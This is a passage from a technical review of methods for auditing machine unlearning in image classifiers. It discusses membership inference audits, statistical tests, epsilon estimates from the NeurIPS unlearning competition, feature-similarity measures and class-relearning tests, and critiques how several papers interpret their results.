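*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, which shares several authors with the RULI paper, instead chooses the deleted samples at random. It argues that this is more realistic because an attacker neither knows nor controls which samples the developer will delete. Random samples also give a better estimate of what happens to a typical person. RULI's 22.75% applies to the vulnerable 2.5% or so of CIFAR-10, so it isn't the share of all deleted pictures that an attacker can identify.

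In RULI's default audit, over half the pictures in the forget set are vulnerable, which is also unlikely in practice. Naderloui and colleagues therefore added ordinary pictures until only 5% of the set was vulnerable, and adjusted SCRUB's settings to suit. The attack still identified 8.7% of the vulnerable pictures at a 1% false positive rate, so the risk to them didn't depend on the artificial mixture.

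The argument for testing chosen samples is that each person is owed privacy. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a "defence" that reveals whether one person's record was in the training data. When it is tested on 50,000 records, any attack's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by at most 1 in 50,000, so the defence looks excellent. Adding more records improves its score but does not protect that person. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) also suggests that people who know they are at risk may be more likely to ask for deletion. If so, random forget sets contain too few of them.

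An attack could look better than it is if the forgotten pictures chosen to test it were more unusual than the unseen ones. RULI avoids this by drawing both from the same vulnerable group. A classifier given the pictures but not the model's outputs could distinguish forgotten from unseen CIFAR-10 pictures only 52% of the time.

RULI probably still understates the worst case, because it averages over hundreds of vulnerable pictures. In Aerni and colleagues' test of ordinary training, the attack identified 63% of the 500 most vulnerable pictures, but it identified the single most vulnerable one 99.9% of the time. They recommend testing deliberately mislabelled pictures instead. With 500 of these, they came close to the worst-case figure using 64 models rather than 20,000.

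A list of vulnerable samples also goes out of date when the data changes. Carlini and colleagues removed the 5,000 most vulnerable pictures from CIFAR-10 and retrained from scratch. They expected the share of training pictures that LiRA identified at a false positive rate of 0.01% to fall from 1.5% to 0.1%. It fell only to 0.6%, because pictures that had been safe became the new outliers. Anna's photograph may pass an audit today because the data contains a few similar ones, then become easy to recognise once other people have those deleted.

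## What do statistical tests show?

Membership inference attacks make a guess about each sample. A statistical test instead compares two sets of outputs and measures how plausible it is that both came from the same distribution. The sets might be the confidence values for one photograph from many unlearned models and many retrained models, or one model's outputs on the forget set and on unseen pictures. The result is a p-value, a distance between the distributions, or an estimate of the $\varepsilon$ in the formal definition of unlearning. Hayes and colleagues also describe U-LiRA as a hypothesis test, but its decision is based on a single output of a single model.

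The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a simple example. For every value $x$, the evaluator calculates what share of each set lies at or below $x$. The test statistic $S$ is the largest difference between the two shares. For sets of $n$ and $m$ outputs, *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the standard approximation

$$p = 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(-1)^{k-1}e^{-2k^2 S_{\text{adj}}^2}, \qquad S_{\text{adj}} = S\sqrt{\frac{nm}{n+m}}.$$

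The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. If $S$ is 0.15 and each set has 200 outputs, $p$ is about 0.02, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evaluator concludes that the distributions differ. With 40 outputs in each set, the same $S$ gives a $p$ of about 0.76. The p-value therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference.

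### Estimating ε from an attack's errors

The NeurIPS competition tested each forgotten face separately by comparing unlearned and retrained models' outputs for it. Triantafillou and colleagues used the errors of simple attacks to estimate $\varepsilon$, which limits how much more likely any result can be after unlearning than after retraining, or the reverse.

Take one face and a rule that labels some outputs "unlearned" and all others "retrained". Let FPR be the share of retrained models that the rule wrongly labels "unlearned", and FNR the share of unlearned models that it wrongly labels "retrained". The definition of unlearning has to hold for the set of outputs labelled "unlearned". An unlearned model's output falls in that set with probability $1-\text{FNR}$, and a retrained model's with probability FPR, so

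$$1-\text{FNR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta.$$

It also has to hold for the outputs labelled "retrained", which gives

$$1-\text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FNR} + \delta.$$

Solving both for $\varepsilon$ gives the smallest value consistent with the attack's success:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}}\right\}.$$

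Suppose the logits for Anna's photograph average 8 in unlearned models and 6 in retrained ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A threshold of 7 mislabels 15.9% of each group. With $\delta = 0$, the estimate is $\log(0.841/0.159) \approx 1.67$. Since $e^{1.67}$ is about 5.3, unlearned models produce a logit above 7 about 5.3 times as often as retrained ones.

A weak attack would make the unlearning method look good, so the competition tried many thresholds for each face and kept the largest estimate. Some rules used one threshold. Others used two and assigned every output between them to the more sharply peaked distribution. These were needed because some unlearning methods produce outputs in a narrow band in the middle of the range that retrained models cover.

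Keeping the largest estimate can make the result depend heavily on chance. In the example of Anna's photograph, if the threshold is 9 instead of 7, about 15.9% of unlearned models are above it but only 0.135% of retrained ones, and the estimate rises to 4.8. With 1,024 models in each group, 0.135% is only one or two models. Triantafillou and colleagues discarded a threshold if exactly one of its error rates was zero, assuming they had too few models to measure that rate. If both were zero, they set $\varepsilon$ to infinity. If neither was zero, they kept the threshold, even when one rate came from a single mislabelled model.

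The competition's $\hat\varepsilon$ is therefore a noisy estimate, not a guaranteed lower bound. To check how much this affected the results, the researchers chose thresholds on one set of models and measured the error rates on another. The forgetting scores rose somewhat, so the original procedure had slightly understated how well the methods unlearned, but the ranking of methods stayed the same.

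### From single faces to one score

Each face earns points according to its estimate, and the forgetting score is the average over the forget set. The points halve with every additional 0.5 of $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{H}(\varepsilon) = \frac{2}{2^{\,n(\varepsilon)}}, \qquad n(\varepsilon) = \left\lfloor \frac{\varepsilon}{0.5} \right\rfloor.$$

Anna's photograph, with an $\varepsilon$ of 1.67, scores one eighth as much as a face with an $\varepsilon$ below 0.5. The formula numbers the bins from 0, but the accompanying text numbers them from 1. The choice changes every score by a factor of two but doesn't affect the ranking.

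This scoring hardly distinguishes between exposed faces and extremely exposed ones. A face with an $\varepsilon$ of 3 already adds only 1/64 of the maximum, so raising its $\varepsilon$ to 6 barely lowers the method's score. Triantafillou and colleagues considered scoring each method by its worst face, but decided against it because they worried that it would be too pessimistic and because many methods were similar in the worst case. That is a sensible choice for ranking methods, but a method with a good average score can still leave some people's faces extremely exposed.

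During the competition, entrants saw neither the faces nor the attacks. The organisers ran each entry 512 times, always starting from the same original model, and compared the results with 512 retrained models. All 512 runs had to finish within eight hours, which left less than a minute for each.

The later analysis used 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models per estimate. Its most thorough version trained new models for each of 20 repetitions, for a total of 20,480 of each kind. Reusing the original and retrained models across repetitions gave similar scores and the same ranking. Starting every run from one original model, as the competition did, underestimated the entry called Fanchuan, possibly because that method adds no random noise of its own and so produces less varied models.

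The amount of compute these tests need is an obstacle outside research. If a developer has to train hundreds of models to check an unlearning method, retraining one model to fulfil the deletion request would take less computation. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that developers could use one round of testing for many requests, but only if a method that works on one forget set reliably works on the next.

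### What the ranking showed

Most of the leading entries deliberately damaged the model to erase the forgotten samples, then repaired its accuracy by training it on the retain set. Sebastian reset nearly all the main weights, while Kookmin reset only the 30% of convolutional weights with the smallest gradients. Seif added random noise to the weights. Fanchuan pushed the outputs on forgotten faces towards equal probabilities for all age groups, then alternated between separating those outputs from the outputs on retained faces and repairing the model.

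Resetting weights may help because the model then no longer fits the retain set, so the repair phase changes it far more than plain fine-tuning would. The model has to relearn much of the retain set, this time without training on the forgotten faces. The competition didn't test this explanation directly.

Several of the seven entries in the analysis beat the five older methods, both on forgetting alone and after the adjustment for lost accuracy. Sebastian had the best forgetting score, but its score fell the most after that adjustment. Plain fine-tuning came last on forgetting.

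The comparison favoured the entries because their developers had spent weeks improving the score that the organisers used. To compensate, Triantafillou and colleagues also tuned the older methods to maximise that score. When they then tried all the methods on 30,400 handwritten characters with little or no further tuning, only some of the entries still beat the older methods. Random relabelling outperformed several entries after light tuning, and the researchers found no settings that worked for Fanchuan. Sebastian was by far the best without any tuning. The ranking is therefore good evidence about one face dataset but weaker evidence about which method to use elsewhere.

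Some faces had an $\varepsilon$ close to the highest measurable value under all 12 methods, while others were easy for every method to forget. The methods also differed in ways that the average $\varepsilon$ doesn't show. For example, the entry called Forget left very few faces with an $\varepsilon$ above 4, unlike the other leading entries. A developer who cares most about badly exposed people might reasonably prefer Forget to a method with a higher average score.

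### Can a test against retrained models be too strict?

With enough data, a good test will detect any difference between two distributions, even a harmless one. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) proves this for a family of tests that shuffle the labels of two sets of samples to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. Under certain assumptions, the probability of detecting any fixed difference approaches 1 as the sets grow. Approximate unlearning almost never reproduces retraining exactly, so an evaluator who trains enough models can expect nearly every method to fail the test.

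One of the distances in this family allows for a tolerance. For two output distributions $P$ and $Q$, it is

$$\mathrm{HS}_{\gamma}(P\|Q) = \sup_{0 \le g \le 1}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[g] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}[g].$$

With $\gamma = e^{\varepsilon}$, these outputs satisfy the definition of unlearning exactly when this distance is at most $\delta$ in both directions. An evaluator can therefore test whether a method stays within a chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ without requiring it to match retraining perfectly.

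Ribero and colleagues argue that distance from a retrained model is the wrong measure of forgetting, because it can reflect harmless side effects of unlearning as well as a failure to forget. They propose a relative test of whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original one. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes much the same point as Goel and colleagues, that a retrained model reflects only one training recipe.

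The relative test avoids failing a method for trivial differences, but it sets a low standard for privacy. Suppose Anna's photograph has an average logit of 10 in original models and 6 in retrained ones. An unlearning method that lowers it to 7.5 passes because 7.5 is closer to 6 than to 10, yet an attacker could still recognise the photograph. A method that lowers it to 3 also passes, although such a low logit could also make the photograph stand out. Passing is still useful evidence that a method has removed more than it left behind.

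### Testing a group of pictures without retraining

A developer who chose approximate unlearning to avoid retraining may have no retrained model to compare with. At ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, presented a test that needs only the unlearned model, some retained pictures and some unseen ones. It judges whole groups of forgotten pictures:

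1. The evaluator draws a group from the forget set, such as 1,000 pictures, and splits it into two halves.
2. They record the network's activations for each picture, usually from the second-to-last layer.
3. They calculate the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) between the halves, shuffle the order of the second half, and repeat this 200 times.
4. They do the same for a group of retained pictures and a group of unseen ones.
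5. If the forgotten group's 200 values are distributed more like the unseen group's than the retained group's, the test classes it as unseen.

HSIC normally measures whether paired observations, such as the heights and weights of the same people, depend on each other. With $n$ pictures in each half, the formula is

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(KHLH).$$

The matrix $K$ contains the similarity of each pair of pictures in the first half, $L$ does the same for the second half, and $H$ subtracts the averages. Two pictures have a similarity of 1 if their activations are identical and close to 0 if their activations are very different. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on a group leaves a shared footprint in the weights, which makes the two halves depend on each other.

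That explanation doesn't hold up. The proof splits the dependence between the halves into four terms and removes three of them because the samples from the two halves are independent and centred. The same reasoning removes the fourth term, which the proof keeps. The method also never compares a picture in one half with a picture in the other, and it pairs them at random. If $\bar k_1$ and $\bar k_2$ are the average similarities within each half, the average HSIC over all possible shuffles is exactly

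$$\frac{n^2(1-\bar k_1)(1-\bar k_2)}{(n-1)^3}.$$

The value therefore depends on how varied the activations are within each half. Training pushes pictures from different classes apart, probably more strongly for pictures the network has trained on. This would explain why those groups get higher values, and the test would then measure something close to confidence.

The test can work even if the explanation is wrong. Zhang and colleagues checked it on retrained models whose training groups they knew. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of training groups that the test finds with the share of its "training" labels that are correct. A perfect test scores 1, and labelling every group "training" scores 0.67. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the data deleted, the test scored 0.88 with 400 pictures per group, 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.97 with 2,000. For a simpler network, AllCNN,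 it scored 0.61, 0.66 and 0.82, so groups of 400 or 1,000 gave no useful result because they scored below 0.67.

They then applied the test to unlearned models, using 100 groups of 1,000 forgotten pictures for each. In these ResNet-18 results, the attack column gives the success rate of a population attack based on confidence:

| Model | Forget-set accuracy (%) | Attack success rate | Groups classed as unseen (%) |
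|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.25 | 0.30 | 87.0 |
| Random relabelling | 98.63 | 0.29 | 84.0 |
| SalUn | 98.53 | 0.29 | 52.4 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 90.56 | 0.42 | 50.8 |
| Unroll | 99.21 | 0.30 | 3.0 |

Unroll, a method from Thudi and colleagues, matches the retrained model's attack score, but the new test classes only 3% of its groups as unseen, so the test clearly detects a trace that a population attack missed. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that Unroll would have passed existing measures in general. However, its forget-set accuracy is six points above the retrained model's, a gap far too large to be chance with thousands of forgotten pictures.

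The other rows are harder to interpret. The test wrongly classes 13% of the groups as training data even for the retrained model, which never saw them. For ℓ1-sparse, the test's F1 score on groups of known origin was 0.62, so we can learn very little from the 50.8%. The results for SalUn varied by more than 20 points between runs. The 100 groups also come from the same few thousand pictures, so they overlap and aren't independent.

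Random relabelling looks almost as good as retraining, but the test may be unable to detect relabelling's typical fault, which is that it tends to leave forgotten pictures with unusually low confidence. If this makes their activations less varied than those of unseen pictures, their HSIC values fall below the unseen group's and even further below the retained group's. The test then classes the pictures as unseen, although they are easy to recognise. If the values overlap with neither group, the two distances are equal, and the published algorithm counts a tie as unseen.

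Testing 100 groups of 1,000 pictures took about 22 seconds, plus less than a second to run the pictures through the network. This speed makes the test useful to a developer who suspects that an unlearning method has done almost nothing, as with Unroll.

### Estimating how much of the forget set looks unseen

Zhang and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer for each group. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, instead estimate what share of the forget set resembles unseen data. Their method, Statistical Membership Inference, treats the network's features for the forget set as a mixture:

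$$F_u \approx (1-\rho)F_m + \rho F_n, \qquad 0 \le \rho \le 1.$$

Here $F_u$ is the distribution of features for forgotten samples, $F_m$ for training samples (members) and $F_n$ for unseen samples (non-members). A $\rho$ of 0 means the forget set still looks like training data, and a $\rho$ of 1 means it looks unseen. One passage in the paper instead uses $F_n$ for retained members and $F_m$ for non-members, and the algorithm uses $D_n$ for both the unseen data and the data under audit. The formula makes sense only if $F_m$ refers to members and $F_n$ to non-members, as in the rest of the method.

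The basic version, SMI, chooses the $\rho$ that best reproduces the covariance of the forgotten samples' features. Let $\mu$ stand for a mean, $\Sigma$ for a covariance matrix and $d = \mu_n - \mu_m$ for the difference between the two reference means. A mixture then has the covariance

$$\Sigma_u = \Sigma_m + \rho\,(\Sigma_n - \Sigma_m) + \rho(1-\rho)\,d\,d^{\top}.$$

Covariances are hard to estimate from small samples, so a second version, SMI-M, uses a kernel to convert each distribution into a single vector, again written $\mu$, that captures more of its shape. It then finds

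$$\rho^* = \arg\min_{0\le\rho\le1}\ \lVert \mu_u - (1-\rho)\mu_m - \rho\mu_n \rVert^2.$$

In one dimension, if the average logit is 9 for training pictures, 6 for unseen ones and 7.5 for forgotten ones, the forgotten average is halfway between the other two, so $\rho$ is 0.5. This could mean that the model has half forgotten every picture, or that it has forgotten half of them completely and the rest not at all. In the second case, unlearning would do nothing for the people whose photographs are in the remaining half.

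Sun and colleagues tested the method on retrained models, for which the correct answer is 100%. Across three image datasets and three types of network, SMI-M gave 89.8% to 94.0%, the LiRA attack gave 78.6% to 90.5%, and RULI gave 73.1% to 91.2%. SMI-M took 4.3 seconds for one audit, including 200 resamplings to estimate the uncertainty, whereas training a single shadow model took 41 minutes.

These tests include only models that have forgotten completely. A method that always reported "100% forgotten" would therefore beat all the others, even though it could never detect a failure. To show that SMI-M can also detect failures, the researchers would need to test it on models with a known amount of remaining influence.

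The comparison includes three approximate methods whose true degree of forgetting is unknown. SCRUB scored between 62% and 78%, fine-tuning between 55% and 69%, and a method that perturbs weights according to their estimated importance between 33% and 45%. The comparison doesn't include the original model, so it isn't clear what a model would score before any unlearning. Without that baseline, fine-tuning's score of 55% or more isn't evidence that it removed over half of the forget set's influence.

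### Does a failed attack prove forgetting?

Sun and colleagues argue for SMI on the grounds that a failed membership attack doesn't prove that a model has forgotten. They are right, because an attack can fail when its rule is too crude, as when a population attack misses what U-LiRA detects. It can also fail because it tests only for signs of training data when unlearning has left signs of a different kind.

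Their evidence for it is weaker than the claim itself. They derive an upper limit on an attack's error that includes the term

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\infty}(F_t\|F_u)},$$

where $F_t$ is the distribution of the features that the attacker trained on. The term grows as these features become less like those of the forget set, and the paper concludes that such errors are unavoidable. But a higher upper limit only allows for a larger error and doesn't show that one occurs. The term is also above zero when forgetting is perfect, because the attacker trains on a mixture of members and non-members, while a perfectly forgotten set resembles only the non-members.

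In the experiments on retrained models, the attacks labelled too many unseen pictures as training data, so they underestimated how much the models had forgotten. This is a reason to distrust the attacks, but it is the opposite of a failed attack making a model seem to have forgotten more than it has.

SMI can itself create that illusion, because its mixture cannot represent over-removal. If unlearning lowers the average logit of the forgotten pictures to 3 in the example above, that average is twice as far from the training average as the average for unseen pictures is. The best fit would be $\rho = 2$, but the formula caps $\rho$ at 1, so the method reports complete forgetting even though an attacker who noticed the low logits would easily recognise the pictures as training data.

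Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture assumption doesn't always hold. When they forged an unlearning process with adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead the network), the estimate rose far above 10. They suggest treating such a value as a warning, which is reasonable, but it can appear only if the evaluator removes the upper limit on the estimate. An audit should therefore report the unrestricted estimate and how well the mixture fits the data.

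### When a test finds no difference

A p-value above the 5% threshold is often treated as stronger evidence than it is. *DP2Unlearning* (2025), for example, compares language models with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and interprets a p-value of at least 0.05 as good forgetting. Such a result means only that the test didn't detect a difference. The models may be alike, or the test may have had low power, meaning little chance of detecting a real difference.

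With very little data, a test may be unable to detect any difference, however large. A table of critical values in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) shows that with three outputs in each set, no result can reach the 5% level. Suppose an evaluator trains three unlearned and three retrained models, and every unlearned model is more confident about Anna's photograph than every retrained one. If the two groups were alike, chance would still separate them completely in 2 of the 20 possible orderings, or 10% of the time. That is above the 5% threshold, so the unlearning method would pass despite the complete separation.

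More data has the opposite effect. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) used the same test on language models and found that every method scored worse when the forget set was five times larger. Larger forget sets may be harder to unlearn, but the paper points out that the p-value measures how detectable a difference is, not how large it is. Two methods' p-values are therefore comparable only if the samples were the same size.

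The number of data points can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference between training and unseen pictures with a p-value of $4.73 \times 10^{-11}$, calculated from 200 shuffled HSIC values for each group. Each group's 200 values all come from the same pictures, so more shuffling would lower the p-value without adding any information about the model.

A better approach is to decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, then pass a method only if the data rule out anything larger. This often takes more data than evaluators have. With 200 outputs in each set, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic has to reach about 0.136 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test will often miss a real difference of 0.1.

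### Forgotten pictures need a fair comparison group

The competition compared the outputs of unlearned and retrained models on the same face, so differences between faces couldn't affect the result. Without retrained models, evaluators have to compare a model's outputs on forgotten pictures with its outputs on other pictures. If the two groups of pictures come from different sources, the model may respond to them differently even if it never trained on either.

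A test can also miss traces of training if its comparison groups are unsuitable. Suppose a customer asks to delete only pictures of horses, while the comparison groups contain all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The network's activations for the horses will be much more alike than those for ten different classes, which lowers their HSIC values. Zhang and colleagues' test would then tend to class the horses as unseen, even if the model retained everything it had learned from them. The researchers avoid this in their own experiments by deleting pictures at random.

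The evaluator could instead compare the horses with retained and unseen pictures of horses, with as similar a mix of breeds and settings as possible. They can also run the test on the original model, which did train on the deleted pictures. If the test classes them as unseen even in that model, it can't show that unlearning worked. SMI needs the same precautions and enough pictures. Sun and colleagues found that its estimates settled at about 20 samples per class, so Anna can't use it to check whether the model has forgotten her single photograph.

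## Where else can a trace remain when the correct label looks forgotten?

Most of the tests so far depend on how a model scores a picture's correct label. Those scores are of little use to an evaluator when a developer deletes a whole class, such as every automobile in CIFAR-10. The retrained model gets every automobile wrong, and an unlearned model can match it by never answering "automobile". The two models may still differ in the labels they give instead, in their internal features, or in how quickly they would relearn the class.

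Deleting a class can also involve personal privacy. If a face-recognition system treats each person as a class, granting Anna's deletion request means deleting a whole class.

### A retrained model takes cars for trucks

In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) studied how retrained models label pictures of a class left out of their training. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without automobiles labelled most of them as trucks, the most similar remaining class. Models retrained without one of the other classes also assigned its pictures mainly to one or a few similar classes. An unlearned model that labels automobiles as a mix of frogs, ships and horses also has zero accuracy on them, but its errors clearly differ from those of a retrained model.

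*Unlearning Isn’t Forgetting*, which appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, turns this into a test called the class membership inference attack (CMIA). Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, a doctoral thesis, describes the same idea under the name MIA-NN. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator trains three models on the retained classes only.
2. For each retained class, they train a small classifier to separate test pictures of that class from test pictures of the other retained classes. It sees only the model's logit for the class in question.
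3. They apply these classifiers to test pictures of the deleted class. The retained class that claims the largest share of them is the nearest neighbour, which for automobiles is trucks.
4. They train the truck classifier again on the unlearned model's logits and measure what share of automobiles it takes for trucks.

The table gives that share for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the second column, the attacker has none of the developer's training data and trains a single comparison model on separate pictures.

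| Model | With the retained data (%) | With separate data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 90.1 | 83.1 |
| TREW | 83.6 | 86.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.7 | 66.8 |
| Random relabelling | 35.2 | 26.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 17.1 | 12.8 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 11.0 | 9.2 |
| SCRUB | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| SalUn | 6.5 | 2.1 |

These figures are the share of automobiles that pass for trucks, so the target is the retrained model's 90.1%, and SalUn's 6.5% is the worst result in the table. The paper calls the figures the attack's accuracy, which makes 6.5% look like excellent protection. An attacker who sees 6.5% can be confident that the developer didn't retrain the model and that it once learned to recognise automobiles.

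This barely shows in the usual scores. Averaged over all ten classes, fine-tuning and SalUn both had zero accuracy on the deleted class, and a common population attack labelled 96.5% of its pictures "not training data" after fine-tuning and 96.3% after SalUn, compared with 100% after retraining. But the average CMIA score was 84.8% for fine-tuning and 9.6% for SalUn.

SalUn's random labels may explain its low score. They train the network to treat an automobile as equally likely to be a frog or a truck. Fine-tuning doesn't train the network on automobiles at all, so its predictions for them can drift towards the nearest class, as they would in a retrained model. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it. Fine-tuning scored well, but its accuracy on the remaining classes fell to 85.6%, compared with 94.8% for retraining.

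To run CMIA, an evaluator needs the model's logits or probabilities for every class, some pictures of the deleted class, and enough data to train at least one comparison model, but not the unlearned model's weights. The pictures of automobiles come from the test set, so the result shows that the class was in the training data, but it doesn't show whether any particular photograph was. In the paper's formal game, the attacker has to tell an unlearned model from a retrained one, so CMIA tests efficacy.

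### How TREW reweights the probabilities

The same researchers propose a remedy, Tilted REWeighting (TREW), that tries to predict which labels a retrained model would give. It starts from the original model's probabilities for a picture $x$ of the deleted class $f$, removes the probability of $f$, and scales up the rest so that they sum to one:

$$\tilde p(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)}{1-p(f\mid x)}.$$

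This isn't enough, because retrained models lean towards similar classes more strongly than the original model's leftover probabilities suggest. TREW therefore gives extra weight to each remaining class according to its similarity $s_y$ to the deleted one:

$$q(y\mid x) = \frac{\tilde p(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta s_y}}{\sum_{j\ne f}\tilde p(j\mid x)\,e^{\beta s_j}}.$$

The similarities come from the network's last-layer weights for each class, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the tilt. The developer then fine-tunes the model to produce $q$ on the deleted class and the correct labels on the retained classes.

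Suppose the original model gives a picture 90% for automobile, 4% for truck, 3% for ship and 3% for aeroplane. Excluding automobile and rescaling the rest gives 40% for truck and 30% each for ship and aeroplane. At the default $\beta$ of 10, the truck class gets about 1.4 times the average weight of the other classes. If ship and aeroplane both have that average weight, the target becomes roughly 48% for truck and 26% each for ship and aeroplane.

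The tilt greatly affects the score. In a separate set of runs, 47.2% of automobiles passed for trucks with no tilt and 82.1% with $\beta = 10$. With $\beta = 20$ the share rose to 98.6%, but accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues describe the 98.6% as even stronger robustness, but by their own standard it is too high, because the retrained model scores 90.1%.

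A version of TREW that calculated the similarities separately for each picture did worse, at 65.6%. The researchers suggest that retrained models treat all pictures of an unfamiliar class in much the same way, so the differences between pictures only add noise.

TREW reduces the trace without removing it. Its score on automobiles is 6.5 points below the retrained model's, while each kind of model's scores vary by only 1 to 1.5 points. If that spread is typical, an attacker who used 87% as the threshold would usually tell the two apart. Averaged over all ten classes, TREW scores 95.8% and retraining 95.3%, so TREW must score higher than retraining on some other classes to offset its low automobile score.

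U-LiRA, used here to tell unlearned models from retrained ones, was still right 71.1% of the time against TREW. TREW barely improved on SCRUB, against which U-LiRA was right 71.9% of the time. The paper's abstract reports that TREW reduces the gap on this test by 19%, but that figure matches only a variant that updates two randomly chosen layers, which lowered U-LiRA's accuracy to 67.7%.

### The last layer can do all the forgetting

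An image classifier has an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and a last layer, which turns the features into scores for each label. A developer can make the deleted class disappear from the outputs by changing only the last layer. In one experiment from *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, fine-tuning the whole network left accuracy on the deleted data at 47.7%. Fine-tuning only the last layer left the encoder unchanged but lowered that accuracy to zero, with 93.2% accuracy on the retained data.

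Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, examined whether methods that can change the whole network still do something similar. They trained a ResNet-50 on about 1.28 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes, then deleted 100 to 300 classes. Most earlier studies had deleted a single class from a much smaller dataset.

Their main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two models group the same pictures. Let $K$ contain the similarity of every pair of pictures according to one model's features, and $L$ the same for the other model. Then

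$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}},$$

where HSIC is the measure of dependence that Zhang and colleagues used. This is the standard form. (The formula printed in the paper doesn't give 1 for two identical models, so it is probably a misprint.) If two models agree on which pictures are alike, CKA is close to 1, or 100%, even if the individual numbers in their features are quite different.

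The second measure tests how useful the features are on a new dataset. The evaluator computes features for all its pictures, then labels each test picture by a vote among the five reference pictures with the most similar features. Kim and colleagues did this for household objects, 200 species of birds, and a mixture of photographs, paintings and sketches.

After unlearning 100 random classes, every model had features closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's. This is not strong evidence of a remaining trace, because the original and retrained models were themselves 88% similar. A network trained on the other 900 classes learns much the same features as one trained on all 1,000, so a method that leaves the encoder unchanged produces features close to both models'.

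Kim and colleagues therefore built a harder test by deleting the ImageNet classes most similar to those in one of the new datasets. The table shows the results of deleting the 100 classes closest to the bird dataset. Pseudo-labelling trains the model to give each deleted picture the most probable label among the retained classes. DUCK moves the features of each deleted picture towards the centre of the nearest wrong class.

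| Model | Test accuracy, deleted classes (%) | Test accuracy, retained classes (%) | Bird species recognised from features (%) | CKA with retrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 | 74.3 | 23.9 | 100.0 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.6 | 75.5 | 37.3 | 75.0 |
| DUCK | 8.5 | 73.6 | 33.6 | 78.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 28.4 | 74.9 | 34.5 | 66.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 20.1 |

Pseudo-labelling comes within 1.2 points of retraining on both accuracies, but its features identify 37.3% of the birds, compared with 23.9% for the retrained model and 43.4% for the original. Pseudo-labelling therefore kept about two-thirds of the advantage that the original model got from training on the deleted classes, and about three-quarters when the researchers deleted 300 classes.

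Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining trace to a shortcut. Changing the last layer is the easiest way to get the outputs right, and the usual objectives require nothing more. In support of this explanation, they found that features and accuracies were similar whether all the layers could change or only the last one.

Low similarity to the original model can be a sign of damage rather than successful unlearning. After gradient ascent, a model's features resemble no other model's, and it can hardly recognise anything. Kim and colleagues suggest that a developer without a retrained model could use similarity to the original as a rough guide to how much unlearning has taken place, but gradient ascent would get one of the best scores on this measure. The measure is safer alongside a check that the features still work. *Erase at the Core* (2026), for example, trains several layers to lose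 the deleted classes, and reports both performance on the retained set and a fall in similarity to the original, mostly in the later layers.

These tests require access to the encoder, and a retrained model for comparison. The measurements took 38 seconds for the bird dataset, but retraining took 78 hours. SMI also uses features but doesn't need a retrained model.

The result shows only that the unlearned model's features are still more like the original's than a retrained model's would be. It doesn't identify anyone's photograph, or even prove that a given class was in the training data. Kim and colleagues accept that their test is too coarse for single samples, since removing one picture would hardly change the features as a whole.

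### Relearning needs a comparison

If a model still has the features for a deleted class, it might be able to relearn the class from very few examples. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on a few deleted pictures didn't restore the class effectively in image classifiers. The paper's own attack works better. It averages the pictures' features into a prototype, or typical example, and uses that to set the last layer's weights for the class.

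But recovering a class this way doesn't show that the model trained on it. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) ran the prototype attack on ten classes from TinyImageNet, one at a time, using a vision transformer. Accuracy on the deleted class rose from zero to an average of 85% in the retrained models, which had never trained on it. In the fine-tuned models it rose to only 5%. A model with good general features can apparently learn a new class quickly, and an evaluator who tested only the unlearned model could easily mistake this for memory of the deleted class.

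Here the unlearned models relearn the class more slowly than the retrained models learn it, and this difference could also reveal that a model has been unlearned. *UNO* (2025) found both faster and slower relearning in image generators. After 50 training steps with 20 examples, every unlearned model had recovered more of the deleted class than the retrained model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, but less on MNIST. Each result comes from a single run with 128 generated pictures, so the exact sizes of the differences are not very reliable.

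### Timing how fast a class comes back

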